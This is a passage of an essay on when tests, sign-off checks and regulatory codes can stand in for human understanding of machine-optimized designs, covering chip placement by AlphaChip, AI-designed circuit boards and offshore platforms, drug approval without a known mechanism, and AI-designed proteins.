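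Thompson did not think success was guaranteed, because nobody can test circuits under every combination of conditions. Five conditions with ten settings each give 100,000 combinations. At five seconds per test, testing one circuit under all of them would take nearly six days, and Thompson's search scored 250,000 circuits. A search can therefore test circuits under only a sample of the combinations.

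The larger difficulty is that people can vary only the conditions they think of. Layzell could have made the oscillators tolerate different temperatures by varying the temperature during the search, but nobody would have thought of switching a soldering iron on and off at the next bench. An explanation helps engineers identify such conditions. An engineer who knows that a capacitor sets an oscillator's frequency can look up what affects capacitors, but nobody can do this for Thompson's circuit until the timing mechanism is known. An explanation can still be incomplete. Engineers understood how refrigerators worked but didn't anticipate that the refrigerants would damage the ozone layer.

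Field trials partly solve the problem. If a hundred people use a device in a hundred places for a year, damp, dust, rough handling and other people's equipment all vary without anyone having to list them. But a part may have to last thirty years, and a condition that occurs once a decade will probably not turn up in the trial.

### What would settle it

These cases show that a design can pass its tests by relying on something nobody knew to vary, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Thompson and Layzell deliberately left their searches unconstrained, and researchers shared the simulator stories because they were surprising. Commercial designs are subject to far more constraints and checks.

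A fair comparison would use many pairs of designs, each matching a conventional design with an optimized one that nobody can explain, both made to the same specification. A separate team would test fresh copies of both under conditions that neither group of designers had considered. If the optimized designs failed no more often than the conventional ones, or if robust optimization removed the difference, the case for relying on measurement would be much stronger.

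Another experiment would test whether explanations lead to better tests. Two groups of engineers would receive the same designs, and only one group would also get an explanation of how each design works. Both groups would list the conditions they would want to test. The designs would have known weaknesses, so the organizers could count how many each list would expose. If the group with the explanations did no better, there would be little reason to demand explanations for the sake of testing, at least for that kind of design.

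## Machine-placed chips: when a written specification can stand in for understanding

Thompson's circuit could rely on stray physical effects because nothing in its score ruled them out. Companies that make digital chips rule out most such effects with written rules that programs check before anyone manufactures the chip. Digital chips are probably the strongest case for letting a written specification stand in for understanding, since programs have long arranged more gates on a chip than any person could inspect.

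### Why moving a block leaves the logic alone

A chip has dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and arithmetic units. Engineers describe a block's logic in code, and a program turns the code into a *netlist*, which lists the block's components and the connections between them. Most are standard cells, tiny logic gates that can number in the millions. The rest are *macros*, which are much larger ready-made components, mostly memories. A block may have a few hundred of them. Macro placement, which means deciding where the macros go, comes early because the standard cells and wires have to fit into the space that the macros leave.

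Moving a macro changes the lengths of the wires but not the netlist. The same memory still connects to the same gates, so the block's logic stays the same. Longer wires delay signals and take more power to charge and discharge. Each region also has room for only so many wires, so a bad placement may leave no legal way to route them all.

Placement can make a logically correct block give wrong answers by slowing its signals. Registers, which store values, update on the ticks of a clock. At 1 gigahertz, a signal has 1,000 picoseconds to get from one register through the gates to the next. If the registers take 70 of these, the gates 700 and the wires 200, the 30 picoseconds left over are called *slack*. If a designer then moves a memory so that the wires take 280, the slack falls to −50, and the second register may store an old value. The logic is still right, but the chip is reliable only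 at about 950 megahertz or below.

Macro placement used to take people months. Li, Wang and colleagues describe in *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026) how experienced designers do it. They usually put macros near the edges and keep connected ones together. Then they check the layout for narrow channels and for macros whose pins face away from the logic they serve, and fix these before running slow, expensive software. A colleague can usually see why each macro is where it is.

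### How AlphaChip places macros

Google's AlphaChip does the same job by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from scores on its own attempts. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) describe it in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature*. The program divides the block into a grid and places the macros one at a time, largest first. A simpler method then spreads out the standard cells, grouped into a few thousand clusters, as if springs connected them. Only then does the program receive a score:

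$$R = -\,\text{wirelength} \;-\; 0.01 \times \text{congestion} \;-\; 0.01 \times \text{density}$$

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is in the worst places, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. Wirelength is an estimate, since no wires exist yet. For each connection, the program draws the smallest rectangle around the pins and adds its width to its height. Pins at (2, 1), (5, 3) and (3, 7) need a rectangle 3 wide and 6 high, so the estimate is 9. Commercial design software would score placements much more accurately, but it can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one, and the program needs tens of thousands of attempts.

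The program first practised on 20 blocks from Google's AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and then spent up to six hours on each new block. Mirhoseini and colleagues compared its layouts of five blocks with those of Google's designers and called the program's layouts superior or comparable on all key measures, but the detailed results are mixed. Compared with the human layout of one block, the program's took up 16% less area and used 12% less power, but its timing shortfalls added up to 170 nanoseconds rather than 98. Some shortfall is normal at this stage because later steps can repair it.

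AlphaChip's layouts also looked different from those of human designers, who like macros in regular arrangements without notches or pockets of wasted space. AlphaChip tended to produce a rounder, less regular shape, with the macros in a ring around the standard cells. Mirhoseini and colleagues can explain the ring, which shortens the wires by keeping the gates close to all the memories. They also noticed that the program places macros on the same data path near one another, and suggest that its neural network represents such macros in similar ways. Neither observation explains why a particular memory is in one spot and not two grid squares to the left. So the layouts are only partly explainable, somewhat like the optimized brackets whose general shape engineers can follow.

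### What sign-off guarantees

Before manufacture, an AlphaChip layout has to pass the same sign-off as any other. Four kinds of check matter most.

*Equivalence checking* establishes that two versions of a circuit compute the same thing. For example, "(a and b) or (a and c)" needs three gates, and "a and (b or c)" needs two. There are only eight combinations of inputs, so anyone can check by hand that the two always agree. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about $10^{22}$ years. So a checking tool builds a combined circuit that outputs 1 whenever the two versions disagree, and tries to prove that no input can produce a 1. If it succeeds, the versions agree on every input. Engineers repeat the check after placement, because later tools add amplifying gates to long wires and swap some gates for others.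 The proof can be too hard for the tool to finish, especially for multipliers, and then the engineers don't learn whether the versions agree.

*Timing analysis* covers every path a signal could take without listing them all. If a signal passes through 20 stages and can take either of two routes at each, there are over a million paths. But the tool needs only 40 delays, because it calculates the latest possible arrival time after each stage from the previous stage's latest time and the two delays. It also checks that no signal arrives too early, a fault that slowing the clock doesn't fix. The delays come from tables for different temperatures, voltages and manufacturing variations, so the analysis covers the whole permitted range before the chip is made, whereas Thompson learned of his circuit's sensitivity to temperature only by testing it. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the tables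 and of the engineers' description of the clocks.

*Design rule checking* compares the drawn shapes with the factory's list of rules, such as how narrow a wire may be and how close it may come to its neighbour. If a layout passes, the factory expects to make it reliably. Individual chips can still have defects, so companies test each one after manufacture.

*Layout-versus-schematic checking* identifies the transistors and connections that the drawn shapes would form and checks that they match the netlist. This catches missing wires and wires that touch by mistake.

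The checks link the engineers' code to the shapes that the factory prints, and nobody has to know why a macro is where it is. This works because chip designers accept only the kinds of circuit that the tools can analyse. Timing tools cannot handle interconnected feedback loops without a clock, so a chip company would have rejected Thompson's circuit however well it performed. The checks also assume that components affect one another only through drawn connections, or through a few known side effects that have their own checks, such as interference between neighbouring wires. Reviewers can rely on the extensive physics knowledge of the people who wrote the rules without having it themselves.

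### What AI changes

Before AlphaChip, commercial software already placed millions of standard cells without anyone reviewing each position. Sign-off therefore stopped depending on people reading the layout long ago, and machine-placed macros don't change that. But placing macros by machine takes away one of the last parts of a block's layout that a person could look at and explain.

Google used AlphaChip in its products anyway. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, which went to manufacture in August 2020, 15 in the v5p in 2021 and 25 in the Trillium in 2022. Google's Axion processor, a general-purpose chip for data centres, has 7 more. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its most advanced chips.

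Goldie and colleagues write that they "had to work for a long time" to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the metrics. They think the team's caution makes sense, because its job is to deliver efficient and reliable chips, and it can't take unnecessary risks.

This is some evidence that good scores alone don't persuade the people responsible for a product, although it comes from one company and from the people whose method was being tested. The team didn't necessarily want an explanation. The early scores came from a stage before detailed routing, and an engineer could reasonably doubt that they would hold for the finished design. In production, an outside company did the detailed routing and the clock wiring, so a placement could still have caused trouble months later. The growing number of layouts in each generation suggests that the team was persuaded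 mostly by seeing earlier ones work.

An engineer who didn't place the macros may also find it harder to make late changes. If the logic team enlarges one memory a month before manufacture, the designer of a tidy layout knows which neighbouring macros can move. With AlphaChip, the team would probably run the program again and repeat the checks, which is practical when placement takes hours.

Optimization can also leave a chip with little timing margin. If a path has 300 picoseconds of slack, a tool that is saving power will swap in slower gates that use less power until most of the slack is gone. After it does this across the chip, thousands of paths may barely meet the timing limit, much as an optimized panel can buckle in two ways at the same load. If the delay tables are slightly wrong, many paths then fail together. Conventional software has done this for years, and engineers respond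 by requiring extra margin, which they can write into the specification as a number.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), chip-design researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce Google's results in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They complained that Google had not released all its data and code, so they had to reconstruct parts of the program. They also found that the program used information from an earlier placement by commercial software, which could improve the results significantly. The *Nature* paper had not mentioned this. They compared the program with human experts, a commercial tool and other methods on public chip designs, and did not find the advantage that Google had reported.

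Goldie and colleagues replied that Cheng's group had skipped the method's main strength, which is practice on earlier blocks. They said the group had also used a twentieth as many processes to gather training experience, stopped training too early, and tested on older manufacturing technology. They also ran the program on one TPU block without the earlier placement and found the results hardly changed. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, made harsher accusations, including one of misreporting. *Nature* investigated and in September 2024 published an addendum that upheld the paper.

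Outsiders still can't settle whether AlphaChip beats the best commercial tools. Google says it won a blind internal comparison against two of them in 2020, but the tools' licences forbid publishing the details. Google and AlphaChip's critics argued about baselines, computing power and test cases, not about whether people could read the layouts. If the critics are right, Google's chips have somewhat longer wires or use more power than necessary, but this would not make their results wrong, because sign-off checks correctness separately.

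### Machine placement in 2026

Researchers have since focused on the gap between the score and the finished chip. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), at Nanjing University and Huawei, write in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* that learning programs often fall short of expert layouts because they mainly minimize wirelength. Experts also care about qualities that are hard to express as a number, such as the absence of awkward notches. Instead of trying to write the expertise down, the group took 50 layouts made with an expert's help, broke each into a sequence of moves, and trained a model to prefer the expert's move over a random one. The resulting program performed about as well as the expert on the design it had learned from. But one of the group's models picked out the expert's move much less reliably when tested on a very different design.

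The reasons behind a good layout apparently can't be written down, at least not easily, but they affect the finished chip through wire lengths, timing and rule violations, all of which software can measure. A program that lacks the unwritten preference for tidy layouts may search less well, but the checks on its results are no less reliable.

Li and colleagues use AI agents that look at a picture of the layout, propose positions, and revise them after reading the design software's reports. The researchers judge the layouts only after complete routing. On eight square designs, the agents cut the total timing shortfall by 61% compared with conventional methods. On long, narrow versions of the same designs, the agents were the only method that routed all eight with at most two rule violations each. On a commercial chip, engineers would have to fix or explicitly waive even those violations. Because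 the agents work from stated principles, such as keeping connected macros together, a reviewer can follow their choices more easily than AlphaChip's.

Other groups still minimize wirelength. Zhou, Liu and colleagues' *RollPlace* (2026) describes a search that starts from several complete layouts and repeatedly adjusts the positions of macros, as a human designer would. They also ran the layouts through an open-source design flow on 19 test cases, and report good results on several measures. So the field has not settled on readable or opaque methods, but it can compare them because the same tests apply to both.

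### When AI changes the circuit

Placement doesn't change a chip's logic, but AI systems have begun to change the logic too. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best, had improved an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU. Engineers had already heavily optimized the circuit. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, and the changed circuit had to pass checks that it still computed the same function.

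A circuit may keep a bit it doesn't need. For example, the sum of two numbers between 0 and 7 is at most 14, which takes four binary digits. If a circuit keeps a fifth digit, it is always 0, and an equivalence checker can prove that removing it doesn't change the circuit's results. The reviewer doesn't need to know how the system found the simplification.

Sometimes a bit is unnecessary only because the inputs never exceed a certain size in practice. The engineers then have to give the checker that limit as an assumption, and the proof doesn't cover larger inputs. The circuit may give wrong answers if another team later reuses it for larger inputs, even though the proof was valid.

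AlphaEvolve's change was also easy to read. The system wrote it in Verilog, a standard language for describing circuits, and Google's chip designers confirmed that it was correct. According to Google, conventional software used later in the design process independently found the same saving. The example shows that AI can change a circuit safely when a strong check exists, but it offers little evidence about how people would handle a change that no engineer could follow.

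Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) describes a bolder case in a neighbouring field. Its AI model was given written specifications for eight quantum circuits and a program that automatically checked and scored each attempt. Because people had decided beforehand what counted as correct, they could leave the search almost entirely to Claude, which improved on the best published circuits, in some cases by a factor of ten or more.

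Chip companies are also using AI more widely. The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* reports that Anthropic is using its models to help design its own AI chips, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026) says the team has 15 people. A team that small would have to rely heavily on automatic checks.

### Claude's circuit boards

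Engineers have fewer automatic checks for circuit boards, which connect finished chips and other parts, than for the chips themselves. Diode Computers, a New York company that makes boards, says it works on design tools because its founders once built a chip that worked at the first attempt, but then the board failed.

Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (November 2026) describes a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet that Claude designed. All three worked without circuit fixes. About a year earlier, Anthropic's models could not reliably lay out a board. According to EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026), Claude worked from a short request and supplied the technical specifications, schematics, board layouts, firmware and parts lists. Diode assembled the devices under Claude's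 direction. For the speakerphone, Claude moved some signals to other pins on a chip, which relieved crowded wiring and freed space on the board. OpenAI also advertises circuit-board design as an ability of GPT-6 Astra. Posch (2026), in *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?*, notes that OpenAI's claim starts from a schematic provided by someone else, and asks whether it holds outside controlled conditions.

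People can probably still read Claude's schematics. A schematic shows catalogue parts and the connections between their pins, and an engineer can check against the manufacturer's data sheet that a chip gets the right voltage. Diode has also had Claude draft schematics in Zener, its open-source language for describing boards as text. *The schematic is source code*, an online explainer, points out that engineers can then review and compare versions as programmers do with software, and that a compiler turns the text into a layout. Nasheed Ur Rehman of Diode says that customers put the company's boards into test stands, planes and robots, so someone has a strong reason to want designs that people can review.

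This may not last. As with the chips that Lee and colleagues discuss, rewarding a model only for results would not steer it toward familiar circuits. A board with 2,000 parts could use only catalogue components and still be too complicated for a reviewer to follow. The simplest remedy would be to require readability, for example by having the model build boards from a library of circuits that people have already reviewed. Diode and Anthropic have been building such a library.

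A harder problem is that Claude also wrote the specifications, and may have left out something the customer wanted. The layout has no earlier version whose behaviour a program could compare with its own, as equivalence checkers do for chips. The specification is therefore probably the most useful document for a person to read, because it is short, in plain language, and about things the customer understands. The working prototypes are good evidence about ordinary use, but they don't establish how the devices will hold up over years or whether they would pass commercial certification.

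### Where the checks stop

A chip can pass sign-off and still not work. In a 2024 industry survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens, only about 14% of chip projects got a fully working chip from the first manufacturing run, and mistakes in the logic were the most common cause of failure. Equivalence checking doesn't catch mistakes in the engineers' code, because it only checks that the layout's logic matches that code.

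Some of the specifications for the checks depend on people's understanding of the circuit. For example, engineers tell timing tools to ignore certain paths, such as one that carries signals only during factory testing. If the chip actually uses that path in normal operation, the tool can pass a chip that fails in use. Engineers may write hundreds of these exceptions, and getting each one right requires understanding that part of the circuit. An AI system could write them too, which again raises Lee and colleagues' worry about one system writing both a design and its tests.

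Analog and radio circuits have no check as strong as equivalence checking. A digital gate treats any voltage near zero as zero, so small disturbances disappear at the next gate, but an analog circuit passes them on. In the radio chips that look like QR codes, the metal's shape also determines what the circuit does, so moving a square changes its function and not just its speed. Reviewers have to simulate and measure the circuit at selected frequencies, and can miss problems at the others. Most digital chips also contain some analog circuits, such as the ones that generate the clock.

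Security is harder still, because it also depends on what an attacker can make the chip do. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a weakness in processors from several major companies. To save time, these processors guess which instructions will come next and start on them early. If the guess is wrong, they discard the results, so programs still compute what the instruction manual specifies. But the discarded work leaves traces in the processor's fast memory, and an attacker can recover secret data by timing how long later reads take. The processors had conformed to their specifications for years, because no specification prohibited leaking secrets through timing.

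A layout can itself cause leaks. Some security chips split each secret into two random-looking halves, so that neither reveals anything alone. If the wires carrying the halves run side by side, they can interfere with each other and weaken the protection, and none of the four sign-off checks tests for this. Engineers who know about the problem can add a rule that keeps such wires apart. Without the rule, a program that optimizes wirelength doesn't account for the risk, though a designer who knew what the wires carried might have separated them anyway.

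### A comparison that Google could make

Google is in a good position to test whether sign-off is enough for machine-placed blocks. Its TPUs contain blocks placed by AlphaChip and blocks placed by people, on the same chip, made in the same factory and put through the same checks. The company could count the faults that appeared after manufacture in each group and trace their causes. If the AlphaChip blocks had no more layout faults than the others, reviewers would have good reason to disregard whether a person or a machine placed the macros.

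Goldie and colleagues list only 57 layouts. If none had a layout fault that sign-off missed, the upper limit on the fault rate would be about 5% with 95% confidence, by the rule of thumb $3/n$. This assumes the layouts are a random sample, but engineers may have given AlphaChip the blocks they expected to be easy. A fairer comparison would randomly assign blocks to AlphaChip or the designers over several generations of chips.

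A broader study would examine every fault a company found in its finished chips over ten years to see whether a written check could have caught it. Because engineers already turn many failures into new rules, the study would count how many faults each year were of a kind that no existing rule covered. If that number has fallen steadily, even as chips have grown more complex, the gap between written specifications and what people know about digital circuits is narrowing. If it has stayed level, companies will still need engineers who understand the circuits well enough to suspect a fault before a rule exists.

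## How structural parts and medicines are approved without a full explanation

Chip companies can rely heavily on written checks because they reject any circuit that their tools cannot analyse. Nobody can restrict the sea or the human body in that way, but engineers still approve aircraft parts whose shapes a program found, and drug regulators approve medicines whose workings nobody knows. They use codes and trials that took decades to develop. These approvals depend on understanding, but mostly of how structures break and how patients come to harm, which people can have without understanding the particular design.

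### From load cases to proof tests

Suppose an engineer wants approval for an optimized metal bracket that looks like a piece of bone. The engineer first lists the *load cases*, the situations the bracket must survive, such as a hard landing. A simulation then calculates the stress at every point in the bracket for each case.

The engineer compares the results with the *limit states*, the ways in which a structure can stop doing its job. Codes for offshore structures distinguish four. A structure can break or buckle under an extreme load, wear out under repeated loading, move too much for normal use, or collapse after an accident has damaged it. To check strength, engineers divide the stress in a part by the stress the code allows there, and any ratio up to 1 passes. A part stressed to 200 megapascals where the code allows 250 has a ratio of 0.8. To check repeated loading, they add up the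 share of a joint's life that each size of load uses. If a joint can survive a million loads of a certain size, 100,000 of them use a tenth of its life. With a safety factor of 3, the total over 25 years may not exceed one third, which means a calculated life of at least 75 years.

Engineers set the allowed stress by testing the material. For critical aircraft parts, they commonly use a strength that at least 99% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence. They can find it by breaking 299 samples and taking the weakest result, because there is a 95% chance that at least one sample comes from the weakest 1% of the material. These tests are especially important for 3D-printed metal, whose strength depends on how the printer melted each layer. Many optimized parts have to be printed because drills cannot reach their inner curves.

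Inspectors then look for cracks and hidden voids, often with X-rays. For some parts, the manufacturer also does a *proof test*, putting each finished copy under more load than it should face in service to find any that bend or crack.

None of these steps requires anyone to know why a strut curves to the left. But a code's short formulas, such as those for buckling, assume familiar shapes. For an unfamiliar shape, an engineer has to run simulations with deliberate errors in its geometry, because optimized structures can be very sensitive to such errors. Someone also has to choose the load cases.

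### Ribs in the wing of the Airbus A380

Airbus used topology optimization in the early 2000s to design ribs in the leading edge of the A380's wing. The program minimized compliance, a measure of flexibility that does not account for buckling, and thin aircraft ribs tend to buckle before they break. The engineers therefore used the program only to find where the ribs should carry the load. They then drew ribs that a machine shop could cut, and set the thicknesses in a second optimization with limits on stress and buckling. The aircraft first flew in 2005, and European and American regulators certified it in December 2006.

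Aircraft rules require a wing to hold for three seconds under 1.5 times the largest load expected in service. In February 2006 Airbus bent the wings of a complete test airframe until one broke, at about 1.45 times the largest expected load. The break was between the engines, farther out than the optimized ribs. Airbus strengthened the wing with about 30 kilograms of extra material. Regulators accepted calculations that the stronger wing would carry the required load, and did not make Airbus break another one.

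That decision depended on the engineers being able to explain where and why the wing had broken. Their explanation let them use one test to draw conclusions about a slightly different wing, which isn't possible for a part that nobody can explain.

The ribs are good evidence that regulators will approve topology-optimized parts. But the engineers had turned the program's output into something they could explain before they asked for approval, so the ribs are weak evidence about parts that people cannot explain.

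### A floating foundation for a 20-megawatt turbine

In a more recent project, programs did much more of the work. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designed a steel platform to hold up a wind turbine in seas too deep for a fixed tower.

A language model first turns the written requirements, including the sea conditions and relevant rules, into a structured specification. It then runs ordinary engineering programs in sequence and reads their output. The first program is a topology optimizer, which can start from a published reference platform and keeps each element either solid or nearly empty.

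The next program scales the result up to the size of the turbine. A turbine's power grows with the area its blades sweep, so the program multiplies the platform's widths by the square root of the increase in power and keeps its depth the same. Going from 5 to 20 megawatts would double the widths. Another search adjusts the diameters and wall thicknesses of the steel tubes to minimize weight, while keeping the average tilt within 5 degrees and the largest within 10 and meeting limits on strength and fatigue. The structure's natural frequency must not be close to the rates at which the rotor turns and the blades pass the tower, because regular pushes at a matching rate build up vibration.

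If a strength ratio is 1.05 or a program crashes, the system chooses a correction from a fixed set and reruns the step.

Yu and colleagues compared the new design with TuQiang, a 20-megawatt platform that more than 200 researchers and engineers had developed over two years. The new design needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, 8.1% less than TuQiang's 278, which saves about 450 tonnes over the whole platform. Its estimated cost per kilowatt is also 8.1% lower. In simulations of extreme seas, it moves about as much as TuQiang or less.

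The comparison isn't independent, because the group includes TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation. The system also had a finished design to improve on. The new platform is probably easier to understand than the microwave filter or Thompson's circuit, because it consists of columns and braces, which engineers know well from other floating platforms.

### What the approval covers

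The system scores each candidate from 0 to 100. Steel use and cost make up 55% of the score, and capacity, ease of construction and fatigue life make up the rest. Other programs check strength and stability separately, as pass or fail. The search stops when a candidate scores at least 85 overall and at least 60 on each part. The group's best candidate scored 91, and the group sent it to the China Classification Society, which writes and applies technical rules for ships and offshore structures.

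The society's experts put three rounds of questions to the group. The first covered the overall design rationale and whether the group had justified its assumptions and stability calculations. The second covered strength and fatigue under combined loads. The third covered the moorings, the layout of key components, and how loads travel through the structure in extreme conditions. Yu and colleagues answered with further analyses and some changes to the design. Because the system had logged every step, they could trace each number the experts questioned to the calculation behind it.

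The log helps answer questions such as where a fatigue figure came from, but it helps much less with questions about rationale, which people had to answer from their knowledge of floating platforms. So even in a review based on codes, reviewers began by asking for reasons, though mostly for the assumptions and overall layout rather than the shape of each part.

The society then issued an *Approval in Principle*, which certifies that the concept is feasible, meets the relevant rules at that level, and is ready for detailed design. It does not replace approval of the detailed design, inspection during construction, or final certification. The system produces no weld plans or inspection schedule. Yu and colleagues add that breaking waves and winds that blow across the waves need wave-tank tests, and that only a full-scale prototype could support a claim that the platform survives typhoons.

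Two other classification societies have given the same kind of approval to a Chinese company's floating foundations, according to offshoreWIND.biz's *DNV and ABS Give Dual Nod to Wison’s Floating Wind Foundation Designs* (2025). The company said it had already tested a model of one of them under combined wind, waves and currents.

Yu and colleagues argue that the approval also validates their scoring program, which could now screen thousands of designs without outside review. One approval is weak evidence for this. Even if each design the program chose had a 95% chance of rejection, the first would still be approved one time in 20. The group also submitted no low-scoring design, so nobody knows whether the society would have rejected one. The program's scores agreed fairly well with a separate scoring against written rules on 11 existing projects, but those were all types of platform that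 people already build.

### Medicines without a known mechanism

Drug regulators approve medicines even when nobody knows how they work. The U.S. Code requires a company to submit full reports of the studies made to show whether its drug is safe. In 1962 Congress tightened the law so that officials could also refuse a drug for lack of "substantial evidence" that it works, as a federal court explains in *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson*. Under the definition quoted in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson*, a 1970 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, the evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled investigations, and qualified experts must be able to conclude from it "fairly and responsibly" that the drug does what its label claims.

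A company can meet this standard without explaining how the drug works. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, a review of methods for working out how drugs act, notes that the FDA does not require a known mechanism if a drug is safe and has some effect. It gives the example of metformin, a standard treatment for type 2 diabetes whose mechanism is still unclear. However, a company may be able to shorten or skip the middle stage of trials if the mechanism is well understood. *Non-clinical studies required for new drug development* adds that researchers sometimes work out a drug's mechanism when it is already in clinical trials, and sometimes never do.

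Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, classed the mechanism as unclear for 49 (8.4%) of the 583 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, and for 12 (2.8%) of the 424 that the European Medicines Agency approved. Most of the FDA's 49 were among the 185 drugs that only the FDA had approved.

These shares probably understate how much is unknown, because the categories are broad. Lau and Seifert count a drug as an enzyme inhibitor if it blocks an enzyme, whether or not anyone can say why blocking it helps the patient. Still, more than nine in ten new drugs have at least a known target, so approval with no known mechanism is legal but unusual.

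### A generated drug with a known target

People may understand how an AI-generated drug works. The best-known such drug is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Untreated patients live for a median of two to three years.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company found the drug. One AI system ranked possible targets by combining data from patients' tissue, networks of interacting genes, and the scientific literature, and it put an enzyme called TNIK first. Biologists already knew that TNIK takes part in several processes that drive scarring, but nobody had studied it as a target for this disease.

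A second system generated molecules to fit a pocket in the enzyme. The researchers chose the pocket because blocking it is a well-established way to switch off enzymes of this type. They specified which part of the enzyme a molecule should bond to, and favoured molecules that reach into a less common cavity behind the pocket, since this makes a drug less likely to affect other enzymes. The first good molecules bound tightly but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast in laboratory tests. Further rounds of design fixed both problems.

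People therefore understood the target and the intended fit before any patient took the drug, unlike with metformin. They understood less about what the drug would do in the body as a whole. In tests against many similar enzymes, it blocked TNIK most strongly, but it also blocked several others that promote scarring. If the drug helps patients, blocking TNIK may be only part of the reason.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week trial in which 71 patients received one of three doses of the drug or a placebo. The main outcome was the share of patients with at least one adverse event, which ranged from 72% to 83% across the three doses, compared with 71% on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a full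 breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 on placebo.

That result is promising but not conclusive. If we treat the two groups as independent, the difference of about 119 millilitres has a margin of error of about 130, so chance could still explain it. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a 2026 review, also treats the drug's benefit as unconfirmed. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had given the first patient a dose in a phase III trial, the large final stage before a company asks for approval. Regulators will judge the drug on that trial, and a good explanation of TNIK's role won't get it approved if patients do no better.

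### Proteins sorted by experiment

Testing proteins can be so cheap that nobody needs to judge the designs one by one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes small proteins designed to stick to five human target proteins. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, lists the targets, which include PD-L1, a protein that some tumours use to avoid attack by the immune system.

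GPT-6.2 designed the shapes by reasoning and writing code, and specialized biology models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to make. Of 322 proteins tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding, with at least one for every target. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, reported 19%. The two rates come from separate experiments, so they are only roughly comparable. GPT-6 models also rewrote the binding loops of six small antibodies in a second experiment, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound.

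For at least one target, the receptor IL-7Rα, the model could produce reasons for its designs. It first generated two ways the proteins might interact, then explored shapes that would support them. But 287 of the 322 designs showed no binding, although each had looked good enough to make. A reviewer who approved designs because the reasons sounded right would usually have been wrong.

At an 11% success rate, a laboratory that tests 26 designs has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds. A few weeks of testing can therefore replace much of the explanation of why a design works. Bridge builders cannot choose a design this way, because they cannot build 26 bridges to find one that stands.

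A binding test also doesn't show whether the protein sticks to other things, survives in the blood or provokes an immune reaction. Someone has to think of the other tests needed to answer those questions.

### Who chooses the tests

The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) lets the FDA refuse a drug if the company has not tested its safety "by all methods reasonably applicable". Choosing those methods requires knowing how drugs do harm. In the 1990s, doctors found that several common drugs, including the hay fever medicine terfenadine, could fatally disturb the heartbeat. Researchers traced this to a channel in heart cells that the drugs blocked. Companies now routinely test whether new molecules block that channel, whatever they are meant to treat and even if little is known about how they work.

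The choice of outcome to measure can depend even more on a theory. Some trials use a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients would notice. Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, clears a protein called amyloid from the brain. Its two large trials stopped early because they seemed unlikely to show a benefit, and later analyses of the data disagreed. The FDA accepted the fall in amyloid as a surrogate endpoint and approved the drug in 2021, on condition that the company later confirm the benefit. The European agency refused approval because it found too little evidence that clearing amyloid helps patients and was also worried about side effects in the brain, as Lau and Seifert describe. The agencies had much the same data but disagreed partly over a theory of the disease.

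A theory of why a drug helps patients can be wrong. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats die more often, so in the 1980s many doctors gave them drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs against a placebo in about 1,500 patients and counted deaths instead of irregular beats. Results published in 1991 showed that 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but doctors were wrong about why that should save lives.

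This is a strong argument for measuring the outcome that people care about, when possible. Measuring it may take many years for slow diseases, and nobody can wait to see whether a platform survives a storm expected once in 50 years. In such cases, approval has to depend on a theory or a simulation.

### Failures that no code foresaw

In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke up in the air after 1,290 and 900 pressurized flights. The company had tested a cabin section through about 18,000 pressure cycles, but it had first put the same section under much higher pressure to prove its strength. The higher pressure had stretched the metal around the rivet holes, so cracks started much later in the test section than in the aircraft. The designers understood the cabin reasonably well and had followed the rules of the time. Engineers have since used separate airframes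 for strength tests and fatigue tests.

People who trust codes can answer that this is how codes get better. Each rule comes from an earlier unexpected failure, and a new part has to pass all of them, whether it is optimized or conventional. The reviewer of either kind of part therefore benefits from thousands of failures, more than any one engineer could remember.

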